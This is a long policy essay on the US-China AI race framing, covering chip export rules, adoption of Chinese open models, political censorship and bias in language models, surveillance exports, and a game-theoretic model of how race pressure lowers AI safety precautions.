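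Counts of active users in each country would be a better measure of adoption, but the companies hold those records and can choose a flattering definition of "active". The counts would also treat someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who uses a model all day at work.

The United States is far ahead in another part of the market, chip exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run there. Actual purchases may be lower.

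Sales records can also be misleading, because companies often buy chips in one country and install them in another. Nvidia has attributed 22 percent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Nvidia's chips can also run Chinese models such as Qwen, so one data center can add to both American chip exports and the use of Chinese models. Cloud services are even harder to track, because a customer in Nairobi may be renting a server in Virginia.

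### From rationing chips to promoting them

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers of access. Some allies were exempt, and small orders from universities and research organizations needed no license. India, Singapore and Malaysia would have faced caps. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would "help build a trusted technological ecosystem around the world" while keeping the best technology from adversaries, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported.

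Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but completed the repeal only in November 2026. The repealing document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), notes that the government never enforced the rule. The caps therefore never stopped a sale, though the prospect of them may have discouraged some buyers.

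The new administration decided to promote American AI abroad instead. In a July 2025 order quoted by CyberScoop, Trump directed the Commerce Department to set up an export program so that American technologies, standards and governance models "are adopted worldwide". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted to move quickly so that American chips would already be installed around the world by the time China could make enough to export its own, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack*.

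The American AI Exports Program started in October 2025 and opened to applications in April 2026. Companies had to form groups that could supply everything from chips and data systems to models, security and finished applications. Under the rules described in Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and each group has to name a target market and the foreign competition there. The rules also favor applicants if American help could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology, so the race framing is part of the selection process.

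The department had received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, 2026, it chose the first 33. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers, and that the sellers will get faster export reviews and help in applying for federal loans. However, unwire.hk's *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026) points out that being on the list doesn't guarantee a company a loan, a license or a customer. At the end of November the program had produced only a list of sellers, and it was too early to judge whether foreigners would buy more.

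Even if they do, the program may not be the reason. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the government might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The business software company Salesforce, one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If it wins a contract in another country, that alone won't show whether the program made the difference. The stronger test is whether a government that was about to choose Huawei changes its mind.

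A second phase lets companies apply, from November 30, for help with a single deal without supplying the full set of products. This is probably closer to what buyers want, since many mix American chips with models from elsewhere.

Officials could defend either policy as a way to beat China, so the race framing can't explain the change by itself.

The Trump administration is also still rationing chips. The same department announced its rule on computing power rented abroad on the day it chose the 33 groups. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Officials said chips sent to these countries were more likely than normal to end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Any country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

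### Pressure to choose a side

Chatham House argued in May 2025 that Washington and American AI companies were asking other countries to make an urgent choice between American and Chinese AI. OpenAI, for example, offered to help foreign governments build on "democratic AI rails" and contrasted them with authoritarian ones. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this approach with China's offers of training, infrastructure and a new world AI organization. Basu expects Beijing to use these offers to win support for state control of AI.

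The race framing may have helped American exports by making the US government more willing to approve sales such as the Qatar deal. It may also appeal to governments that already distrust Chinese suppliers. Basu mentions allegations that Chinese companies have put back doors for spying in equipment they sold abroad.

But a government that wants American AI to dominate may also want to use foreigners' dependence on it, and buyers can see that. Europeans had reason to worry in early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance attacked their regulations and American companies delayed some products in Europe. That April, Microsoft promised to build European data centers and respect European law, which suggests that customers needed reassurance about American suppliers.

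Many governments hedge by buying from both sides or building their own systems. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced with Austria's defense ministry, Späth (2026) argues that no country outside the United States and China can control every layer of AI, so the others can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. He accepts that the two big powers are in a race, but thinks it is a mistake for other countries to compete at the frontier, because open models catch up within months and are good enough for most purposes. If he is right, a middle-sized country has little reason to commit to one side.

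Chatham House would like such countries to go further and build "public AI" together, with shared infrastructure and open models. It points out that India and Brazil have built their own digital payment systems at a fraction of the usual cost. But public AI would need tens of thousands of imported chips, which payment systems don't, and Chatham House itself calls the idea a possible moonshot. Europe has tried to build an alternative to American cloud companies, through GaiaX and other efforts, but remains as dependent on them as before.

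Countries would hedge to some extent even if Americans never mentioned a race. Small states have tried for centuries to stay on good terms with rival powers, and careful buyers avoid relying on a single supplier. The race framing can make countries more nervous, but the evidence that it has changed particular purchases is mostly analysts' opinions.

### Singapore's two suppliers

Singapore buys American chips, hosts many Chinese companies and wants to keep its ties to both countries. Its national research program, AI Singapore, reportedly chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a model for Southeast Asian languages. That would be a typical hedge, because a team can adapt an open Chinese model and run it on American chips without needing anything more from Alibaba.

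The November license rule made the American half of this arrangement less certain. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects. It would affect companies that rent computing power from American cloud providers much less, because those providers are exempt. The rule therefore pushes Singaporeans toward American cloud services. Officials could count that as adoption of American AI, but the rule also makes a national project harder to carry out and gives its planners another reason to worry about dependence.

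So far, the pressure has brought Singapore closer to Washington on enforcement. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, and that officials know exactly where the rest are. He offered to help American inspectors check, as they did in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a local company that American authorities suspect of smuggling chips to China. On November 17 the two governments agreed to work on keeping chips available to trusted users.

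The pressure on companies is stronger. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a license. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summed up the American message as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". Okun and Viterale, who work for a consultancy that advises businesses on such risks, quote him in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. They add that Beijing can punish companies too. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that companies enforcing American restrictions on Huawei's chips might be breaking Chinese law. A data center in Singapore could therefore be unable to obey both governments.

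The harm has been easier to see next door in Malaysia. Shares in two Malaysian companies that build data centers fell nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* cites an analyst who told a Malaysian newspaper that an earlier American chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. Share prices reflect investors' fears, and some of the lost business would have come from Chinese customers, whom Washington wanted to exclude. But delays also affect buyers with no link to China, whom the export program is trying to win.

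Most of this harm comes from the rivalry and the controls rather than the framing. Singapore would need the same licenses even if American officials described them only as a way to stop smuggling. But the framing also raises doubts about what the licenses are for. A government that has heard American officials talk of dominance may suspect that next year's rules will protect American companies' sales, and the exemption for American companies makes that suspicion reasonable.

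### Why people choose Chinese models

Price is an obvious reason to choose Chinese AI, since a school system with a small budget, for example, may not need the best model. Basu writes that Chinese companies' technology is often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives, which makes it attractive in poorer countries. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, argues that Chinese companies keep prices low so that their AI will become widespread even if American models remain better.

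Openness is a separate advantage, although it often lowers the price as well. An organization that downloads a model can keep its data on its own computers and go on using the model if the developer changes its terms or a government imposes sanctions. It can't do that with a closed model, so openness appeals especially to buyers who fear being cut off. Political concerns can therefore lead people to choose Chinese models even if they have no sympathy for China.

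Developers have also switched quickly to models from another country when a better open model came out. In Lambert and Brand's data, the French company Mistral led at the beginning of 2024, then Meta, then the Chinese companies, and each change followed the release of new models. Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58 percent to 4 percent in about two years, though Europe hadn't become that much less popular.

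Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a benchmark based on other models of similar size at the same point after release. Two recent American open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as the benchmark for their size. China's DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. It seems more likely that developers chose Chinese models because they had too few good American open ones than because they disliked the United States. If dislike had been the reason, they would have ignored the American models.

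The importance of local languages is harder to measure, because download figures don't record which language people use a model in. Someone building a service in Khmer or Swahili needs a base model that already handles the language reasonably well and a way to train it on more text. Openness helps with the further training, whichever country the model comes from. How well the model already handles the language depends on what the developer put in the training data, which companies often keep secret.

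Politics probably matters more to governments than to programmers. The article in Stuff suggests that some buyers outside the West may dislike American dominance in technology. But Basu finds that developing countries have used Chinese AI selectively without endorsing Beijing's plans for governing it, and that many still see value in liberal norms. A ministry may run Qwen only because it is cheap and can be kept on the ministry's own computers.

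## Do liberal values spread with American AI?

A ministry that picks the Chinese model Qwen because it is cheap may also get a model that refuses questions about Tiananmen Square. By contrast, many Americans who want to win the race expect free expression and democratic government to spread wherever American AI does.

### The entente and "democratic AI"

Dario Amodei published the most detailed version of this hope in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy": a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by keeping chips and chip-making machines from them. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior. It would also share the benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under Atoms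 for Peace in the 1950s. As more countries accepted, Amodei expected even the worst adversaries to decide they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

Sam Altman had made a similar appeal three months earlier in a Washington Post op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024). It presented a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and an authoritarian one. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, summed up the choice as "democratic AI" against "authoritarian AI". "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," Altman told Axios (2024). He predicted that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI to spy on their citizens and force foreign companies to share user data.

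American officials talk more about standards. When the Commerce Department published its 2025 tests of DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and promised that the United States would keep leading by "setting the standards", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

In Amodei's plan, unlike the others, democracy spreads because powerful governments reward it. He writes in the same essay that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by its nature. American policy so far looks like the entente without the reward for democracy. For instance, the administration agreed to large chip exports to Qatar, a monarchy that allows no political parties. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that for some of its supporters, the strategy was never mainly about democracy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*,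 he reports that people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

If governments don't make democracy a condition of the sale, liberal values can spread only through the AI models themselves. American models would have to reflect liberal values, and using them would have to change what people believe or how governments behave. Crediting the race framing would also require evidence that it gets more people to use American models. There is little sign of that, since buyers mostly choose on price and openness.

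### Censorship in Chinese models

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A company must register its service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), counts 611 services registered by November 2025.

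Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the topics from posts that Chinese censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

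Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals, though. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for two of the other Chinese models was about 8 percent, within the 6 to 10 percent range of the American models.

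Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese models refuse more because they are less capable, or because they learned from Chinese text that already omits sensitive events. Less capable models should also do badly on milder political topics, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 questions that Chinese censors tolerate. If the training text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should behave much more like American ones when questioned in English. All the models refused somewhat less in English, but this difference was small compared with the one between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM refused the least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the view that the rules cause the refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's origin in a university could also explain it. They don't claim to have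 proved that regulation is the cause.

Seven of their nine models date from 2023, and the pattern in newer ones is less simple. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared how often models refuse political requests and equally harmful nonpolitical ones. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. With only eight models, a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

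Changing a few words within a single request gave a clearer result. Each request was for help with something peaceful and lawful, such as criticizing a policy or organizing a petition against it, and was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented town. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They also refused more often when the request involved bringing people together, even to support the government. Studies of Chinese social media had found the same priorities among human censors, who tolerate a lot of criticism but remove posts that could lead people to act together.

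The restrictions on Chinese models mostly protect the Chinese government, which matters in the competition for foreign users. A model that won't help with a petition drive in Shanghai is more likely to help with one in Nairobi, so a Kenyan activist may lose little by using it unless she wants to learn about China.

The language of the question also makes a large difference. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones did, in a test of 190 open questions (Daily Security Review, *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*). The rates were low, however. In one set of results, DeepSeek's V3.1 followed the party's line in 12 percent of its answers in Chinese and 5 percent in English, against 2 to 3 percent for American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to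 Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used a larger set of questions, found agreement with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The users Washington hopes to win over in Latin America and the Middle East would therefore see hardly any of these talking points. CAISI didn't repeat this test when it assessed GLM-5.2.

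Counting refusals may also become less useful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, an August 2026 study of models that interpret pictures, describes a shift from refusing questions to answering them in the state's terms. People who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a smooth, slanted answer gives them no reason to. Pan and Xu think people who know little about Chinese politics are the most exposed.

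### Retraining DeepSeek

Some of the censorship in an open-weight Chinese model is built into the model itself, so it remains when the model runs on an American server. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites research showing that DeepSeek R1's restrictions persist across languages and pass to smaller models that developers train on its answers.

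But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it called R1 1776. It had asked experts to identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. The company reported that in its own tests the new model answered nearly all the sensitive questions and reasoned as well as the original. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) partly confirmed these results. It found that a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 resisted censorship, but that a compressed copy of the model again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's views.

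R1 1776 weakens the claim that adopting Chinese models means adopting Chinese values. To make it, a single company changed an open Chinese model's politics with a few weeks of work. An autocrat could use the same method to remove liberal answers from an open American model. Most users will never retrain a model, however, so the developer's choices still reach most of them.

### What American models carry

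Asking a model directly for its political opinions gives unreliable results, because small changes in the question's wording can change the answer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning ideology. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how favorably the writer seemed to view the person.

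In English, American models described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models did in Chinese. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Western models as a group gave more favorable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. This is good evidence that American models lean more liberal than Chinese ones, at least in English.

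These results are weaker evidence that liberal values depend on America winning. The Western group included French and German models, and Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was among the most progressive. The American models also differed from each other. Google's Gemini favored figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favored those associated with national sovereignty and central authority, so a country that adopts American AI could get either set of preferences.

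American models also answer differently in different languages. The Chinese state publishes enormous amounts of free text, and some of it ends up in American companies' training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of Chinese training text and found that 1.64 percent of the documents shared long passages with state-directed news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

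To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After training on 6,400 of these articles, the model gave a more favorable answer about China than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same events had a smaller effect. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before, so the effect on a commercial model would probably be smaller. Still, Waight and colleagues also asked commercial American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answers were more favorable to the Chinese government.

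The problem extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of its language, and found that commercial models portrayed governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. These results are correlations, and a language can differ from English in many ways besides censorship. But if censorship does explain the pattern, American AI is least liberal in the places where its advocates most want it to spread liberal values.

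### Washington's preferred answers

American officials have also begun to tell developers what their models should say. On the day the White House published its Action Plan, Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which tells federal agencies to buy only truthful, neutral language models. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma that the models must not favor. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism.

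This is very different from Chinese practice, where a company needs the state's approval before the public can use its model. The American order sets conditions only for federal purchases, and a company that dislikes them can sue or sell to somebody else. But developers rarely want to maintain two versions of a large model, so a condition on government sales may affect what everyone gets. Buyl and colleagues had warned in 2024 that officials who enforce political neutrality can easily abuse the power, because nobody can define neutrality without taking a political position.

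The order also makes it harder to present American models as liberal. An official in Brussels or Brasília who hears that Chinese AI is dangerous because the government shapes its answers can now reply that the US government does this too, in a milder form.

### Can a chatbot change someone's politics?

Chatbots can change people's minds when someone sets them up to do it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the most effective techniques also made its claims less accurate.

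Few people ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested something closer to everyday use. About 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that quietly favored one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward. So a slant can influence users who never asked for political advice. But the study measured opinions on one topic, minutes later, so it provides little evidence about whether a Vietnamese accountant who uses Claude for three years will come to care more about free speech.

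The best evidence on how access to uncensored information affects people living under censorship comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. Starting in 2015, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free software to bypass China's internet censorship for 18 months. The study, published as *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), included about 1,800 students. Nearly half of those who got the software never used it, and almost none of the rest used it to read blocked foreign news sites.

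Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, using newsletters and quizzes that offered small rewards for answers found on blocked sites. These students started reading it and continued after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that censors had hidden, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about China's economy, and were more likely to say they planned to leave the country. They passed on little of what they had learned, even to their roommates.

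Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens could access the open internet. Their results also give advocates of American AI some encouragement, because uncensored information did change people once they paid attention to it. A chatbot might overcome the lack of interest that limited the free software's effect, since someone who asks it to explain a novel or plan a trip may come across political facts without looking for them. In an example of the reverse, Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because an inscription praising Mao is nearby.

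American chatbots can hardly spread liberal values in China at the moment, because Beijing began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and American companies don't offer their chatbots there. To use one, an ordinary Chinese citizen needs software that gets around the block, the same kind that the students in Chen and Yang's study ignored. Americans who hope that AI will spread liberal values must therefore mean other countries, and in many of those, people can already read whatever they like online.

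### "Liberty will spread by cell phone"

Americans had similar hopes for the internet. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton urged Congress to open trade with China and said that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem". He said Beijing's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

The Chinese government managed to control the internet. It blocked foreign sites, made Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted, and let them build substitutes good enough that most people didn't miss the originals. Foreign companies that stayed had to help with the censorship. In 2017, for example, Apple removed from its Chinese app store many of the apps that people used to get around the blocks. The government was able to decide what form the internet took in China, whereas Clinton had assumed that Chinese users would get the same internet as Americans.

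The internet did have political effects elsewhere. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of mobile coverage with Gallup surveys from 116 countries. As fast mobile internet reached a region, people there became more aware of corruption and less satisfied with their government, but only where the state didn't censor the internet. The internet weakened these governments without making people liberal. In Europe the main beneficiaries were populist parties, some of them hostile to the liberal institutions that Clinton had in mind.

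AI may turn out differently from the internet because chatbots answer questions themselves. But AI is easier to censor in one respect. A government censoring the internet has to find and block millions of sites, while a handful of companies supply most of the world's chatbots, and each can change all of its chatbot's answers at once. A government can get the changes it wants by making them a condition of doing business.

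### Cameras, standards and laws

AI can affect liberty more directly when police buy it. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied international sales of AI between 2008 and 2021. They found that Chinese companies made 201 deals to export facial recognition, the most of any country, and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

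Facial recognition seems to help governments suppress protests. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same four economists found that Chinese local governments bought more of it after protests, and that fewer protests followed. This is much stronger evidence of a political effect than anything researchers have found for chatbots. It doesn't show that Chinese sales make countries less free, since a government that buys cameras during riots was probably planning to crack down anyway, but the cameras may help the crackdown succeed.

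Democracies sell and use such equipment too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32, and that about half of the advanced democracies used it. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. These companies evidently didn't spread liberal values with their technology.

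A policy to limit this harm would have to restrict sales to abusive police forces, whoever makes the equipment. The race framing instead encourages selling more American technology to more countries. The clearest American action against surveillance exporters came in 2019, when the Commerce Department blacklisted Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies for their part in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. The department's justification was human rights, not the need to win a race. Even then, the blacklist only limited what the companies could buy from America, and they could still sell their cameras abroad.

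Values might also spread through technical standards, and Lutnick isn't alone in caring about them. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were drafting standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many African, Middle Eastern and Asian countries adopt as policy. A standard that specifies what a camera system should record about each person can make surveillance easier in every country that uses it. So there is a case for American engineers to take part and argue for better standards, which they can do without selling more chips. Other democracies have the same interest.

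The European Union has done more than the United States to spread liberal legal rules on AI. Its AI Act bans social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and companies that want European customers have to comply. The United States has no comparable federal law, and the administration is hostile to European regulation, so it is more likely to weaken these rules abroad than to spread them. If liberal values include legal limits on what states may do with AI, those values would fare better in a world that adopted American technology and European law than in one that took both from the United States.

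### Liberal values at home

Critics of the race framing also worry that a US government that believes it must win may excuse surveillance, secrecy or a concentration of power that it would otherwise reject. The magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" and of helping to hand enormous power to a military under Trump's command. The Decoder reports that critics point to his company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, whose software helps immigration officers track migrants.

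In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defense except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He says no democracy should ever direct mass surveillance or mass propaganda at its own citizens.

Within weeks, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested his rule. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect the military from suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News during the dispute that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing.

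Michael used the rivalry to argue against a limit on state power, as the critics predicted officials would. But his remark doesn't show that the race framing caused the dispute. Armies dislike suppliers telling them what they may do, and the Pentagon might have made the same demand if China had no AI industry. American agencies also built up much of their surveillance capacity after 2001, when the enemy was al-Qaeda.

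The Cold War suggests that talk of a contest with an autocracy can make a democracy more liberal or less. President Truman's loyalty program investigated millions of federal employees for signs of communist sympathies. But the rivalry also helped the civil rights movement, as historian Mary Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) describes. Soviet propaganda emphasized American segregation, and in 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial discrimination was damaging the country's standing abroad. The framing helped liberals when they could argue that America would lose the contest by behaving like its enemy. Amodei's rule is a similar argument, but it has not persuaded the Pentagon so far.

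People who accept that the race has costs at home often reply that Chinese dominance would be worse. They have good evidence of how the Chinese government uses such technology when nothing restrains it. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app in Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbors. Some of those people ended up in detention camps. No American program comes close, and it would be easy to choose which of the two systems to live under.

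The reply justifies only those sacrifices of liberty that make Chinese dominance less likely. Secrecy can protect the American lead, because Chinese companies will use the best methods of American laboratories if they are published, but it also reduces public scrutiny. Concentrating computing power in one government project might speed up the work, although it would leave whoever runs the project with few checks on them. But surveillance of Americans, such as the Pentagon's purchases of their data, does not set Chinese laboratories back. A law against it would therefore do little or nothing to weaken the United States' position in the race, however one defines winning.

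## Does the race framing make AI accidents more likely?

People who are determined to win may sacrifice safety as well as liberty. Critics of the race framing worry that an engineer who expects a rival to release a similar model next week has a reason to skip a month of tests. She also has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw, because the rival could learn from it. If talk of a race leads more people to expect rivals to release similar models soon, or makes losing seem worse, developers will release more models with undetected faults.

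Competition can also encourage safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and most are careful because passengers would abandon one whose planes crashed. AI might be different if the first developer to reach AGI captures nearly all the gains, because its rivals could not win customers back later with a safer product.

### A model of a leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes that assumption in a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

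A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower can expect s(1 − e). So it cuts safety to overtake only if

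s − Δ > s(1 − e).

This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e and still win, or be totally safe if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, which amounts to s = min(1, Δ/e).

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
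| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. If enmity rises to 0.8, its expected payoff from staying behind falls to 0.1, and the leader has to cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.25 to stay ahead. Doubling the lead to 0.4 brings the leader's safety back to 0.5.

The payoffs can also make the leader prefer a higher chance of disaster to letting its rival win, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, but the leader refuses to race and stays totally safe. The follower would overtake it with safety just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster would be about 20 percent, compared with 75 percent from racing. But the leader would value this outcome at only 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), and it can get 0.25 by racing.

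In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan means preferring disaster to a rival's victory, which Armstrong and colleagues would represent as an enmity above 1. They mention that possibility but leave it out of their calculations.

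The race framing could affect safety through enmity, since someone who believes Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" will think losing would be very bad. But if a Chinese victory really would be terrible, enmity was already high and the slogan only describes it. The framing can also change people's beliefs about the size of the lead, as when a politician warns that China is right behind.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the inequality uses only the follower's payoffs. If the two sides' enmities differed, the follower's would determine how safe the leader could be without being overtaken. So while the United States is ahead, Chinese dread of an American victory matters more than American dread of a Chinese one. By announcing a race for "global dominance", the White House gives the Chinese a reason to dread an American victory, although there is little evidence that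 such speeches have changed Chinese decisions. American fears would matter more if Americans thought they were behind.

### When rivals can see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens if each team knows only its own capability, or not even that. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a number µ. A large µ means capability counts for more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer in all three cases.

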